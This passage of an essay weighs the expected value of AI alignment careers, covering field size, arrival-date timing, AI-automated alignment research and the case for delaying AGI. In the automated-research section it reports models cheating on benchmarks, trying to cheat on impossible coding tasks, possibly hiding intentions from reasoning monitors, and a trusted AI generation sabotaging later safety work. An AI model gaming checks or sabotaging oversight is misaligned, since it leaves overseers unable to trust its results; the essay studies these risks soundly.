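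A commenter objected that 500 researchers would surely have much more than half the chance of success that 1,000 would, so the next researcher adds less than the average. The commenter suggested assuming instead that each doubling of the field's cumulative work removes perhaps 5 to 10% of the remaining risk. The author responded by adding a correction that depends on how much of its effect the field would keep if it were half as large. If it would keep 70%, and returns diminish exponentially, the marginal researcher is worth about 38% as much as the average one. This lowers the estimate, but far too little to overturn a conclusion that rests on billions of future lives.

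Another reader doubted that anyone could know the shape of the curve. A whole organisation might solve alignment even if one brilliant researcher working alone had no chance, and in that case an extra researcher could contribute more than the average one.

*What is the expected value of working on AI safety*, a 2026 estimate by a first-year university student, uses the commenter's approach and assumes that each doubling of the work removes 5% of the risk. That is about half the reduction in the worked example, where doubling the work from 10,000 to 20,000 researcher-years raises the chance of success from 40% to 46% and lowers the risk from 18% to 16.2%, a cut of 10%. The student says that nobody has measured the reduction per doubling and that the result depends heavily on it.

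The same estimate includes two adjustments that the worked example lacks. New researchers produce less than experienced ones, so a newcomer counts as 0.3 of an average researcher for the first two years. This figure comes from Norwegian universities, where the less productive half of researchers produced about 15% of the output. The estimate also assumes that only 30% of a newcomer's work is additional, because someone else might have filled the job. With both adjustments, a year of a newcomer's work in the worked example lowers the risk by about 0.23 in a million instead of 2.6. The adjustments affect the result more than almost any change to the difficulty range would.

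The 30% is a judgement call, and the evidence for it is ambiguous. Applications to MATS, a large training programme for alignment researchers, are growing 1.8-fold a year, while the number of people who go on to do research is growing only 1.25-fold. The student takes this as a sign that newcomers aren't fully replaceable, but it could mean the opposite, since more applicants per job would make each one easier to replace. The student's interpretation is more plausible if the field is short of people who are good enough, or of experienced researchers to supervise newcomers.

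With its default settings, the calculator estimates that an early career in alignment research is worth as much as donating about $5.1 million a year to charities that save a life for roughly $4,000. In May 2026 the student added a correction. The calculator used a 0.75% chance of AI catastrophe, which the student had attributed to the forecasting group Samotsvety. The group's 2022 estimate was 25%. Changing only that number would make the career about 33 times as valuable. The student now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

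### Who does the work already

If marginal value falls in proportion to the work that others do, we need to estimate how much work they will do. The student cites a count from September 2025 of about 600 people working full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical work, such as policy. The technical group had been growing by about 21% a year. If it had always grown at that rate, its total work would have been about 3,500 researcher-years by the time of the count and would reach 10,000 in 2031. The worked example therefore roughly describes AGI arriving in 2031. If growth continued at that rate until 2040, the total would pass 50,000, and another researcher-year would be worth about a fifth as much. AI systems that did alignment research themselves could raise the total much faster.

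These numbers depend heavily on who counts as an alignment researcher. The September 2025 count found 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Six months later, the business-intelligence firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to*, a column republished in Mint. Among the more than 11,000 employees of those three companies and xAI, it identified 373 full-time safety staff, 119 of them at Anthropic. Glass.ai used a wide definition that included security and protecting users' mental health, so many of the 373 may not do alignment research. Even so, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the figures were too low, and declined to provide their own.

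Headcounts at safety organisations also miss academics who don't label their work as AI safety. In an automated classification of papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences, AI safety's share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 with available full text, only 150 had a confirmed link to a known safety organisation or funder. If the other papers help with alignment, the headcounts understate the size of the field, and an additional researcher adds less.

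Charitable funding is less evenly spread. In the same set of papers, authors credited Open Philanthropy in 120 and the next most-credited philanthropic funder in 10. A small donor therefore has reason to ask whether Open Philanthropy would have funded a project anyway. If so, the donation mostly frees Open Philanthropy's money for something else, which may still be useful but is probably not what the donor intended.

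AI companies have commercial reasons to do some alignment research. A chatbot that ignores instructions or insults customers is hard to sell, so companies will pay to fix those problems whether or not anyone worries about extinction. They have less reason to pay for research that matters only for systems far beyond today's, or for tests whose results could delay a profitable release. How much an outsider adds therefore depends on which kind of work they choose.

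Suppose alignment consists of two problems, and both must be solved. Each has a difficulty between 100 and 10 million researcher-years, independent of the other. By the time AGI arrives, the problem companies care about has received 9,000 researcher-years and the other has received 1,000. One more researcher-year raises the chance of solving both by about 2 in a million if spent on the commercial problem, and by about 34 in a million if spent on the neglected one. This gives outsiders a strong reason to avoid work that companies will do anyway, provided the neglected problem is real and outsiders can make progress on it without access to the companies' best models.

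### When alignment research speeds up AI

Research that companies want to use may also help them build AGI sooner. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give more of the kind people prefer. Safety researchers helped develop it to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down. OpenAI then used it to make ChatGPT, whose success brought money and competitors into the industry. Defenders of this research can reply that companies needed usable products and would soon have found a similar method anyway, and that the work gave researchers practice in aligning real systems.

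One commenter on *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* thinks that much past safety research did harm overall, because it made AI easier to sell. The student suggested accounting for this by assuming a 90% chance that each doubling of the field lowers the risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by 10%, which gives an expected reduction of 8%. The commenter wasn't satisfied, and said people entering the field should first be able to explain why past work did harm and how they would avoid repeating it.

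A cost-effectiveness model published by the research organisation Rethink Priorities gives a small alignment project a 96.4% chance of having no effect by default, according to one commenter. If the project does have an effect, there is a 70% chance that it is good and a 30% chance that it is harmful. If good and bad effects were equally large, the expected harm would cancel about 43% of the expected benefit.

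If AGI is going to arrive anyway, alignment research can't make it more likely, but it can make it arrive earlier, which leaves less time for other alignment work. In the worked example, if the field keeps growing by 21% a year, it does about 1,700 researcher-years of work in the last year before arrival. A project that takes one researcher-year and brings AGI forward by a week therefore prevents about 33 researcher-years of alignment research. If the project brought AGI forward by only about five hours, it would prevent as much research as it contributed.

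Most projects probably don't speed up AGI by anywhere near five hours per researcher-year. If all 10,000 researcher-years averaged that much, the field would bring AGI forward by nearly six years. But a few projects could easily exceed five hours, and they are likely to be the ones that companies adopt most eagerly. Even careless developers in a race will adopt a training method that makes a model both safer and easier to sell. That is a strong point in the method's favour, but those developers will also use it to go faster.

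## When to do the work if the arrival date is uncertain

Someone can be certain that AGI will arrive and still have little idea when. Ord, in *Broad Timelines* (2026), argues that almost everyone should spread their probability over a wide range of dates, because well-informed experts disagree so much. His median date for AI that transforms the world is 2038. He gives about a 10% chance that it arrives within three years and a 10% chance that it takes more than a century.

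Even forecasters known for expecting AGI early have wide distributions over its arrival date. Ord calculates that Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast, for example, implies a 28% chance of arrival in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, and 24% later. Someone who planned only for the next term, the most likely one, would be planning for the wrong period about two times in three.

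### Weighing three dates

The priority of planning for a date is the product of three factors:

probability of that date × leverage if AGI arrives then × value of the future that the work would secure.

Leverage here means how much risk one more unit of work removes. Suppose AGI will arrive at the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, with probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%. To calculate leverage, we reuse the worked example with logarithmic returns and a 30% chance of catastrophe if alignment fails, and assume the field keeps growing by 21% a year. The values of the future in the table roughly follow Mia Taylor's estimates in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), with the value for 2027 set to 1.

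| Arrival | Probability | Researcher-years done by then | Risk removed by one more (per million) | Value of the future | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 5,400 | 4.8 | 1 | 0.96 |
| 2035 | 50% | 25,000 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.65 |
| 2045 | 30% | 170,000 | 0.15 | 0.7 | 0.03 |

Preparing for the early date has the highest expected value because so few people will have worked on alignment by then. It remains more valuable than preparing for 2035, the most probable date, as long as the early date's probability is above about 14%. Preparing for 2045 has little expected value, although that date is more probable than the early one, because the field would have done about 30 times as much work by then.

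The ranking also depends on who is planning. A student who can't contribute anything useful before 2030 should plan for 2035. A whole field should spread its effort across possible arrival dates, because each additional person who plans for 2027 is slightly less useful than the last.

### What to do early and what to leave until later

*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) argues for leaving most direct research until later, because people understand distant problems poorly. Ord imagines a researcher who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer. She might then learn that another risk mattered more, that policy work would have helped more, or that mainstream AI researchers would have solved her problem anyway. If she had waited, she could have made a better choice about what to work on.

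Other kinds of work are more valuable when done early. A movement heading in the wrong direction should change course as soon as possible. Training is worth more at the start of a career than at the end. An hour spent recruiting might lead to a hundred hours of work later, although a movement that grows too fast can lose its values or collapse. Some research also has to happen in sequence, just as builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next. Ord was least sure of this last reason because the business examples he knew had lead times of a couple of years at most.

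He guessed that direct research then might be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much. He still thought some early research was useful because it could show whether the risk was real, win academic respect, and give donors and recruits something concrete to support.

Ord assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away, based on a survey in which the median expert gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040. His current median of 2038 is close to that date, but it is now only 12 years away, and researchers can now study systems that may resemble the dangerous ones. Both changes weaken the case for postponing direct research.

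Ord (2026) warns people who already work on AI risk against dismissing any project that takes five years or more, though he thinks governments and academics still do too little to prepare for an early arrival. A book, for example, needs about five years to have much effect. Since Ord gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within that time, the book keeps 80% of its expected value. He guesses that people whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should stick with it in about half of cases.

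Later work may come too late, and Ord also expects AI safety to be less neglected by then, which lowers the value of each researcher-year. In the three-date example, a researcher-year of direct work that helps at any of the dates has a total priority of 0.96 + 0.65 + 0.03 = 1.64. Suppose a researcher spends the year training newcomers instead, and they start too late to help in 2027. The training has an 80% chance of being in time, but each researcher-year it produces has a priority of only 0.65 + 0.03 = 0.68, so it must produce about 2.4 researcher-years to match the direct work. If the direct work would be obsolete by 2035, as Ord feared in 2014, the training only has to produce about 1.4.

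One reader replied to Ord that most people should still focus on early dates. The reader gives a 50% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within five years, and on those odds Ord's book loses half its value instead of a fifth. The reader also thinks it is easier to plan for a world that resembles the present one, and that work aimed at early dates usually remains useful if AGI comes late, more so than work aimed at late dates does if AGI comes early. The claim about usefulness seems right for general skills and research teams, but less convincing for techniques that depend on how current models work. Ord points out that there were no large language models nine years ago.

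### Whether early dates offer more leverage

In the Forethought note, Taylor and the philosopher William MacAskill question the common view that early dates deserve extra effort. They compare worlds in which AI fully automates AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They accept two standard arguments for focusing on the early date: few people are working on the problem yet, and the risk that AI takes control from humanity is probably higher when AI improves quickly and governments have had little time to prepare.

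However, people who have longer to prepare can build up more money, staff and knowledge. MacAskill and Taylor note that the effective altruism movement has grown by 10–25% a year, which over ten years would multiply its resources by 2.6 to 9.3. But other people's efforts grow too, and if the alignment field grows by 21% a year, the value of a researcher-year falls by a factor of 6.7 in ten years. In the worked example, a donor therefore gains by saving only if the money grows faster than 21% a year or buys much more research per pound later. Forethought thinks money might buy much more research later, because a donor could eventually hire as many equally skilled AI researchers as the money would pay for, without having to recruit them.

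MacAskill and Taylor think people have neglected the value of the future once humanity has avoided an AI takeover. Preventing a takeover does less good if a dictator or a pandemic then ruins the future. They each estimated the chance of a future close to the best possible one, as a product of four probabilities:

| Given no AI takeover (Taylor / MacAskill) | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
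| Fewer than 20 people controlling nearly everything is avoided | 76% / 80% | 80% / 87% | 75% / 80% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good values have power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 14% |
| They reflect well and can bargain with others | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 42% | 40% / 40% |
| Published result | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

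2035 is best in both columns. (Taylor's four figures for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, which leaves the order unchanged.) In 2027, the main worry is that a small group uses fast-improving AI to seize power. They think China is much more likely to lead in AI by 2045, and that a Chinese lead would make extreme concentration of power more likely.

The future is worth 1.29 times as much in the 2035 scenario as in the 2027 scenario by Taylor's figures, and 1.54 times as much by MacAskill's. Someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should therefore focus on 2027 only if they could cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points there. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers who can start immediately meet this condition. Donors probably don't, because new projects can't absorb tens of billions of dollars in a year or two, so they should plan for dates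 closer to 2035. For work that improves the future without reducing takeover risk, such as preventing coups, MacAskill and Taylor tentatively favour planning for 2045. Such work is valuable only if humanity keeps control, which they think is more likely with a later arrival.

One commenter objected that MacAskill and Taylor hardly explain why the United States would lose its lead. They do give some reasons, including that China may learn to make advanced chips and is good at expanding industrial production quickly. But their conclusion depends heavily on this premise, since they had expected later arrival to bring better futures until they thought through the effect of a Chinese lead. They also say that they could easily have ranked 2027 highest if they had made the estimates on a different day.

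Even if Forethought's numbers are right, the third factor, the value of the future, affects the answer less than the number of other researchers does. Forethought's values differ by less than a factor of two across the three dates, while leverage in the worked example differs by a factor of about 30. Someone who finds 2027 and 2035 nearly equal could use the value of the future to choose between them, but it differs too little to make 2045 competitive for ordinary alignment research.

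### If AI systems do most of the research

One reason Ord gave in 2014 for waiting was that later tools might make the research easier. Those tools may now be arriving. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that AI agents had outperformed human researchers on the open alignment problem of training a strong model using only supervision from a weaker one.

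In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) published a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. In it, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten failures in small open models, including deception, compliance with disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy (giving in to a user who is wrong). Five copies of Claude worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each copy read the literature, proposed a way to retrain the model, trained it for about half an hour on a single chip, and checked its benchmark scores before trying again. The researchers threw out methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and they kept one benchmark for each failure hidden from Claude.

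The top method improved scores on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures, and the methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. According to Anthropic, the methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score, depending on the failure.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the people submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while Claude could learn from every attempt. Claude's score was also the best of about 150, so it probably includes some luck. Chen and colleagues say they don't treat this as a direct comparison. They see it as support for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, AI searches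 for promising methods, and people refine them.

The headline figures can also exaggerate Claude's advantage. On deception, Anthropic reports that Claude closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%, but the 20% is the average of six people's proposals. Claude's best method performed only 20% better than the best human one.

Chen and colleagues also started 30 new runs from human ideas and compared them with 30 in which Claude chose its own direction. The human ideas made no clear difference. Claude began every run by reading the published literature, though, so this result doesn't show that human research is useless to it.

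If AI can do this work at about $4 an hour, as it did in the August study, human work may lose much of its value. If returns are logarithmic and AI multiplies the total research done before AGI arrives by ten, another human researcher-year is worth a tenth as much. That assumes AI adds equally to every kind of alignment research, but the study covered failures that people had already learned to measure. Its newer title is therefore more accurate than the original, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

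The answer is different in the earlier example, where two problems must both be solved, because automating one part of alignment can make human work on the rest more valuable. Suppose AI brings the easily measured problem up to a million researcher-years while the other still receives only 1,000. Another human researcher-year then adds about 0.02 in a million to the chance of solving both if it is spent on the measured problem, and about 70 in a million if it is spent on the other. The second figure is twice what it was when the measured problem had received 9,000 researcher-years, because the measured problem is now more likely to be solved, and solving the other is useful only if it is.

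### Work that people would still need to do

Much of that remaining work concerns whether to trust the AIs doing the research. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps to establish that the next one is safe. The first generation has to be trustworthy, or it could sabotage everything after it. But Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone.

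Some research tasks are crisp, such as proving a theorem, while others are fuzzy, meaning they have no clear test of success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. Others are hard even for experts, such as deciding whether good behaviour in an experiment means a much more capable system will also behave well. If people train AI to produce research they approve of, the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones people don't notice. Later experiments would expose these mistakes in most sciences, but in alignment they might come to light only after someone had deployed a dangerous system.

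Combining evidence is another hard task. Suppose each of ten experiments has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about 6 in a million. If all ten rely on the same false assumption, that chance could be 30%. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to be worse when AIs do the research, because copies of one model share the same training and may make the same mistakes.

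The August study is somewhat reassuring about the cruder problem of cheating. Chen and colleagues found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in most of these Claude had resubmitted the same method, hoping for a higher score by chance. But they relied partly on reading Claude's reasoning, and Anthropic accepts that future models may not reveal their intentions there. Models may also cheat more on harder tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks.

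A person choosing alignment work now therefore has reason to avoid tuning methods against existing benchmarks, which AI already does cheaply. Finding failures nobody has measured and building tests for them looks much more useful. So does work on how people can check research they can't fully follow. One approach is to break a hard judgement into easier ones. Another is to train AI on tasks people can check and find out when its good performance carries over to tasks they can't. Both could be too difficult, and AI might eventually help with them too.

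Research on how to check alignment work done by AI has an earlier deadline than alignment research in general, because people need the results before they hand the research over to AI, which may happen well before AGI arrives. A donor who saves money to spend on cheap AI labour in, say, 2035 still needs someone to have worked out by then how to tell whether the AI's results are right.

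## Whether arrival is fixed, and what follows if it can be delayed

One person may be unable to change whether AGI arrives, but it arrives only if people build and use it, and collectively they can decide not to. If enough of them believe that someone will build it anyway, however, they have a reason to build it first, or at least no reason to object, and this makes AGI more likely to arrive.

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, observed that people who feared extinction from AI had mostly dismissed the idea of slowing it down. She found this odd, because the same people were willing to attempt alignment, which is also enormously ambitious. She suspected that they tended to think in all-or-nothing terms, treating a temporary delay as no delay at all and any incentive for companies to build AGI as impossible to overcome.

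### How a belief in arrival can make itself true

Grace illustrates the problem with a game. Two players own ten units of wealth each, and each can build a powerful AI at a cost of one unit. If only one player builds, the builder takes everything the other has. But if anyone builds, there is also a 50% chance that both players lose everything. The expected payoffs to you are:

| | The other player builds | The other player refrains |
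|---|---|---|
| You build | −6 | −1 |
| You refrain | −10 | 0 |

Each player does best by copying the other. A player who thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the other will build does better by building too. So two players who would both prefer that nobody builds may both build, because each expects the other to.

A 50% risk is much higher than most AI researchers' estimates. With Grace's payoffs, a player should build regardless of what the other does if the risk is below 45%, so at 10% the game is an ordinary arms race. However, losing the race in this game is exactly as bad as extinction. If the winner took only two of the loser's ten units, building would be best regardless of the other player's choice only if the risk were below about 8%. Between 8% and 50%, each player should again copy the other. Grace says she made the numbers up and claims only that it is far from obvious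 that AI is an arms race. Whether the United States and China are in one depends heavily on how bad each government thinks it would be to come second.

### Technologies that people have held back

Grace also argues from history. She lists technologies that seem valuable but that people have developed or adopted much more slowly than they could have because of worries about safety or ethics, including nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year. Early researchers on recombinant DNA organised a moratorium on their own work and then agreed on rules that prohibited certain experiments. Genetic modification of humans could make a country more competitive, yet countries have barely pursued it, even without an explicit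 agreement not to. China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies there.

Technologies can also take a long time to arrive when nobody is trying to stop them. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. About 300,000 Americans died of bacterial illnesses in 1930 alone. Grace concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think.

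These examples are better evidence for delay than for prevention. The strep A trials eventually resumed and penicillin reached patients, as we would expect from Bostrom's completion conjecture. Many of the examples also bring benefits more slowly than AI does. A country that cloned its best scientists would wait decades for any advantage, while a company with a better AI model can sell it the same month.

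### Why AI may be harder to hold back

Competition is the usual reason for thinking nobody can stop AI. If American companies slow down, the argument goes, Chinese ones will overtake them, and if careful companies slow down, reckless ones will. Grace replies that people who argue this way tend to think only about what their own country or social circle can do. If the United States would accept limits but is afraid of China, China is in an excellent position to propose them.

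Falling costs are a more serious difficulty. Grace quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to. Computer chips are widespread and published algorithms keep improving, so an agreement among today's leaders would delay AGI only until weaker developers caught up. McAleese adds that cheap hardware could increase the risk, because small teams may have no safety staff and inspectors may not notice them. A lasting treaty would therefore have to limit chips or access to large data centres, as well as today's leading companies.

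Governments would also have to check that others were complying. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, the two countries might suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors verify that their biggest AI centres were idle. Such checks look feasible while training needs enormous data centres. They would get harder if developers learned to train dangerous systems on less hardware or to spread the work over many small sites.

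### Who can change the date

The arrival premise is plausible for one person, such as the graduate student choosing a thesis topic. A government that controls the supply of advanced chips, or a company with a large share of the world's best researchers, has less excuse for assuming it. Grace guesses that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI laboratories would be enough for a decent slowdown, though she admits she has little evidence.

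Even one person's small chance of delaying AGI may matter. In the earlier example with logarithmic returns, one more researcher-year of alignment work lowers the risk by 2.6 in a million. If AGI arrived a year later and the field kept growing by 21% a year, the extra work would lower the risk by about 0.5 percentage points. An advocate whose year of work had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing that delay would therefore lower the risk by about 5 in a million, roughly twice as much as the researcher. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, and delay has drawbacks that research doesn't. But someone who thinks a career in alignment is worthwhile because it lowers the risk by a few millionths can't dismiss a campaign for delay just because it will probably fail.

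### When refraining would be better than building

If people can affect whether AGI arrives, the arrival term comes back into the expected-value formula. Whether they should want AGI at all depends on the conditional risk, *q*, and on how good the future would be without it. If we set the value of catastrophe at zero, building AGI beats never building it only if (1 − *q*) × *Vs* is greater than *V0*, that is, if

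*q* < 1 − *V0*/*Vs*.

Bostrom's 97% is this threshold when *V0* is 40 years of life and *Vs* is 1,400. Someone who thinks a future without AGI would be half as good as one with safe AGI should tolerate a risk of up to 50%. If it would be nine-tenths as good, the limit is 10%. Catastrophes worse than extinction lower the threshold further. If the catastrophe were as bad as safe AGI is good, the 50% limit would fall to 25%.

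Even a person who would rather humanity never built AGI may do more good through alignment research than by trying to prevent AGI. Suppose *V0* is 0.9, *Vs* is 1 and *q* is 20%. The expected value is then 0.9 without AGI and 0.8 with it. Lowering the probability of arrival by one percentage point gains 0.001, while lowering *q* by one point gains nearly 0.01 if arrival is almost certain. This person should work on prevention only if they could lower the probability of arrival by about ten points for every point they could take off *q*. If *q* were 60%, the ratio would be about two to one.

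For longtermists, who care most about the very long future, *V0* depends on whether humanity could become safe without AGI. With a constant hazard rate of 0.1% a year, humanity would survive for another 1,000 years on average. If safe AGI would let it survive for millions of years, *V0* is tiny in comparison and the threshold is close to 100%. But this compares building AGI with never building it, and someone who accepts that humanity should build AGI eventually may still want to wait a century.

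### What a delay is worth

Delay can be valuable even if AGI is certain to arrive some day. It leaves *P* at 1 but lowers *q*, because people can do more alignment work first. We have to weigh this fall in *q* against the chance that something else destroys humanity in the meantime, and against the benefits of AGI that people miss while they wait.

McAleese guessed that a superintelligence launched in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. He used Ord's estimates for asteroids, nuclear war, climate change and other state risks, and found that a year's delay adds about 0.003% to the risk from these sources, roughly 300 times less than the research removes. If those were the only other dangers, humanity could wait for centuries before launching a superintelligence.

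Most of the other risk comes from new technologies, such as engineered pathogens. McAleese adds up Ord's figures for these to about 8% over the century, or 0.08% a year if spread evenly. He guesses that a year of alignment research removes one percentage point of risk. The worked example gives half that, which is still about six times the yearly risk from these technologies. But that risk won't be spread evenly, since it jumps when a dangerous technology arrives, and an aligned superintelligence that came first might help people through it. McAleese concludes that some delay would probably help, but that a delay of hundreds of years would not.

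A model posted on the EA Forum in 2021 shows when to stop waiting. Its aim is to maximise the chance that humanity both survives until launch and launches safely. Waiting helps as long as the chance of a safe launch grows by a larger percentage each year than the background hazard rate. If the launch risk falls at a constant proportional rate *r* and the hazard rate is *h*, the best time to launch is when

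*q* = *h* / (*h* + *r*).

If the launch risk falls by 10% a year and the hazard rate is 0.1% a year, humanity should wait to launch until the launch risk is about 1%. A government that thinks it has a 1% chance of being destroyed each year, perhaps in a nuclear war, would launch when the launch risk is about 9%.

The difference between 1% and 9% creates a problem for alignment research. If researchers publish a technique that cuts the launch risk from 12% to 8%, the threatened government launches immediately, even though humanity would do better to wait. In the simplest version of the model, the technique still helps, because the government would otherwise have launched a few years later at 9% risk. It does harm only if people would have used those years for something better, such as negotiating an agreement.

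### If only people alive today count

Bostrom asks the same question about timing but counts only people who already exist. They die at an average rate of 2.5% a year in his model, and this takes the place of the much smaller chance that humanity goes extinct. His formula gives these waiting times:

| Risk if launched now | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
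| 5% | none | none | 7 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

If safety improves very slowly, waiting gains little, and if it improves very fast, a short wait is enough. Long delays make sense only when the initial risk is high and safety improves at a moderate rate.

With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of eight months. Someone concerned only with humanity's survival would replace the 2.5% death rate with a 0.1% extinction rate, which lengthens the wait to about 29 years. So differences in values can account for most of the disagreement about delay, even among people who agree completely about AI.

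If people care 3% less about each successive year, the threshold for launching now rather than never falls from 97% to about 44%. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones studied the related choice of how many years to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but brings a constant yearly risk of extinction. Bostrom reports that the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer.

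Suppose AI raises incomes by 10% a year, with a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and people value a year of life at six times their annual income. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, the planner should run the AI for 40 years, at a total risk of 33%. If extra income loses its value faster, so that each doubling adds half as much as the one before, the planner should stop after less than five years, at a total risk of under 5%. Bostrom adds that the tolerable risk is much higher if AI also makes people live longer, because they then stand to gain more life as well as more money.

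### Moving fast, then pausing

In his more detailed models, Bostrom separates the time until AGI is ready from a pause between then and its full use. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI is ready, because researchers can then test the actual system and use it to help them. Progress might be very rapid for weeks or months, stay fast for about a year, and then slow down as the easier problems run out. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to pause for months or a few years once AGI is ready. In some, it is even worth speeding up the earlier stage to reach this productive pause sooner.

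The plan depends on developers being able to stop. If AGI arrives because companies and countries can't risk falling behind, the pressure to continue will be greatest when a pause would do the most good. A leading developer could pause without any agreement by using up its lead, and Bostrom finds this option relatively attractive because it needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. But he thinks the leaders are only a few months apart, so the pause might end before the research achieved much. Someone who follows the first half of his advice but can't follow the second will have lost time for alignment research and gained nothing in return.

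Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. Work might move to secret or military projects. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, AI might advance explosively when it ends. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people unwilling to try again. One that governments enforce worldwide could become permanent or require oppressive surveillance. Strict enforcement prevents secret projects but makes oppression more likely. These dangers are reasons to choose a type of pause carefully, but Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of them is.

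In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom is appalled by Bostrom's paper. He objects that it leaves out future generations, who were central to Bostrom's earlier work. He also objects that it judges what is good for existing people by the length and quality of their lives and mostly ignores what they want. Many people want humanity to continue after their own deaths. Haggstrom thinks most people would not accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for a chance to live to 1,000.

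His 1% is a guess about public opinion, but such a preference would lower the threshold. If someone cares about humanity's survival as much as about living another 1,400 years, the threshold falls from 97% to 49%. For it to fall to 10%, she would have to care about humanity's survival as much as about roughly 12,000 years of her own life. Parents who would die for their children may not find so strong a preference strange.

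Haggstrom also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He would require at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone built superintelligence. Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy, and that he has left the interests of future people for later work. Haggstrom calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" and insists that Bostrom take responsibility for what he chooses to publish now and what he postpones. His objection about consent seems the strongest, because a developer who launches superintelligence chooses for everyone, unlike a patient who chooses a dangerous operation for himself.

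### What happened in 2026

In a January 2026 essay covered by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that humanity is entering a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable". According to Quartz, he called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap". In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. If he is right that they are this slow, governments might be able to delay AGI in principle and still act too late.

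On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), and Willison counts 1,324, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They wrote that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the tools for a coordinated slowdown.

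Zvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted to prepare for a possible slowdown and did not call for an immediate one. Still, they would have had no reason to sign if they thought AGI's arrival date was fixed. They hold that no developer can change the pace alone but that all of them together might. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the situation the same way. Amodei can consistently sign such a statement and call the transition inevitable if he means that AGI will come some day, but not if he means that nobody can affect when.

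The US government has already delayed the use of advanced models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to postpone the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers after officials found that it had similar capabilities. These delays were short, and a company that can't release a model may still be able to use it to develop the next one. But they count against the claim that competition makes any restraint impossible. In the worked example, delaying AGI by a month lowers the risk by about 0.04 percentage points, about as much as 160 additional researcher-years would.

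Preventing AGI permanently would be much harder than delaying it. A delay can succeed if a few leading developers wait, but prevention fails if anyone ever builds AGI, including future developers with cheaper hardware. A moratorium on superintelligence has considerable support, with more than 50,000 people signing an open letter for one, according to a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety. But a suspension of several weeks in one country is little evidence that governments could maintain one for decades. It is therefore reasonable to believe that AGI will probably arrive eventually and that people can influence when.

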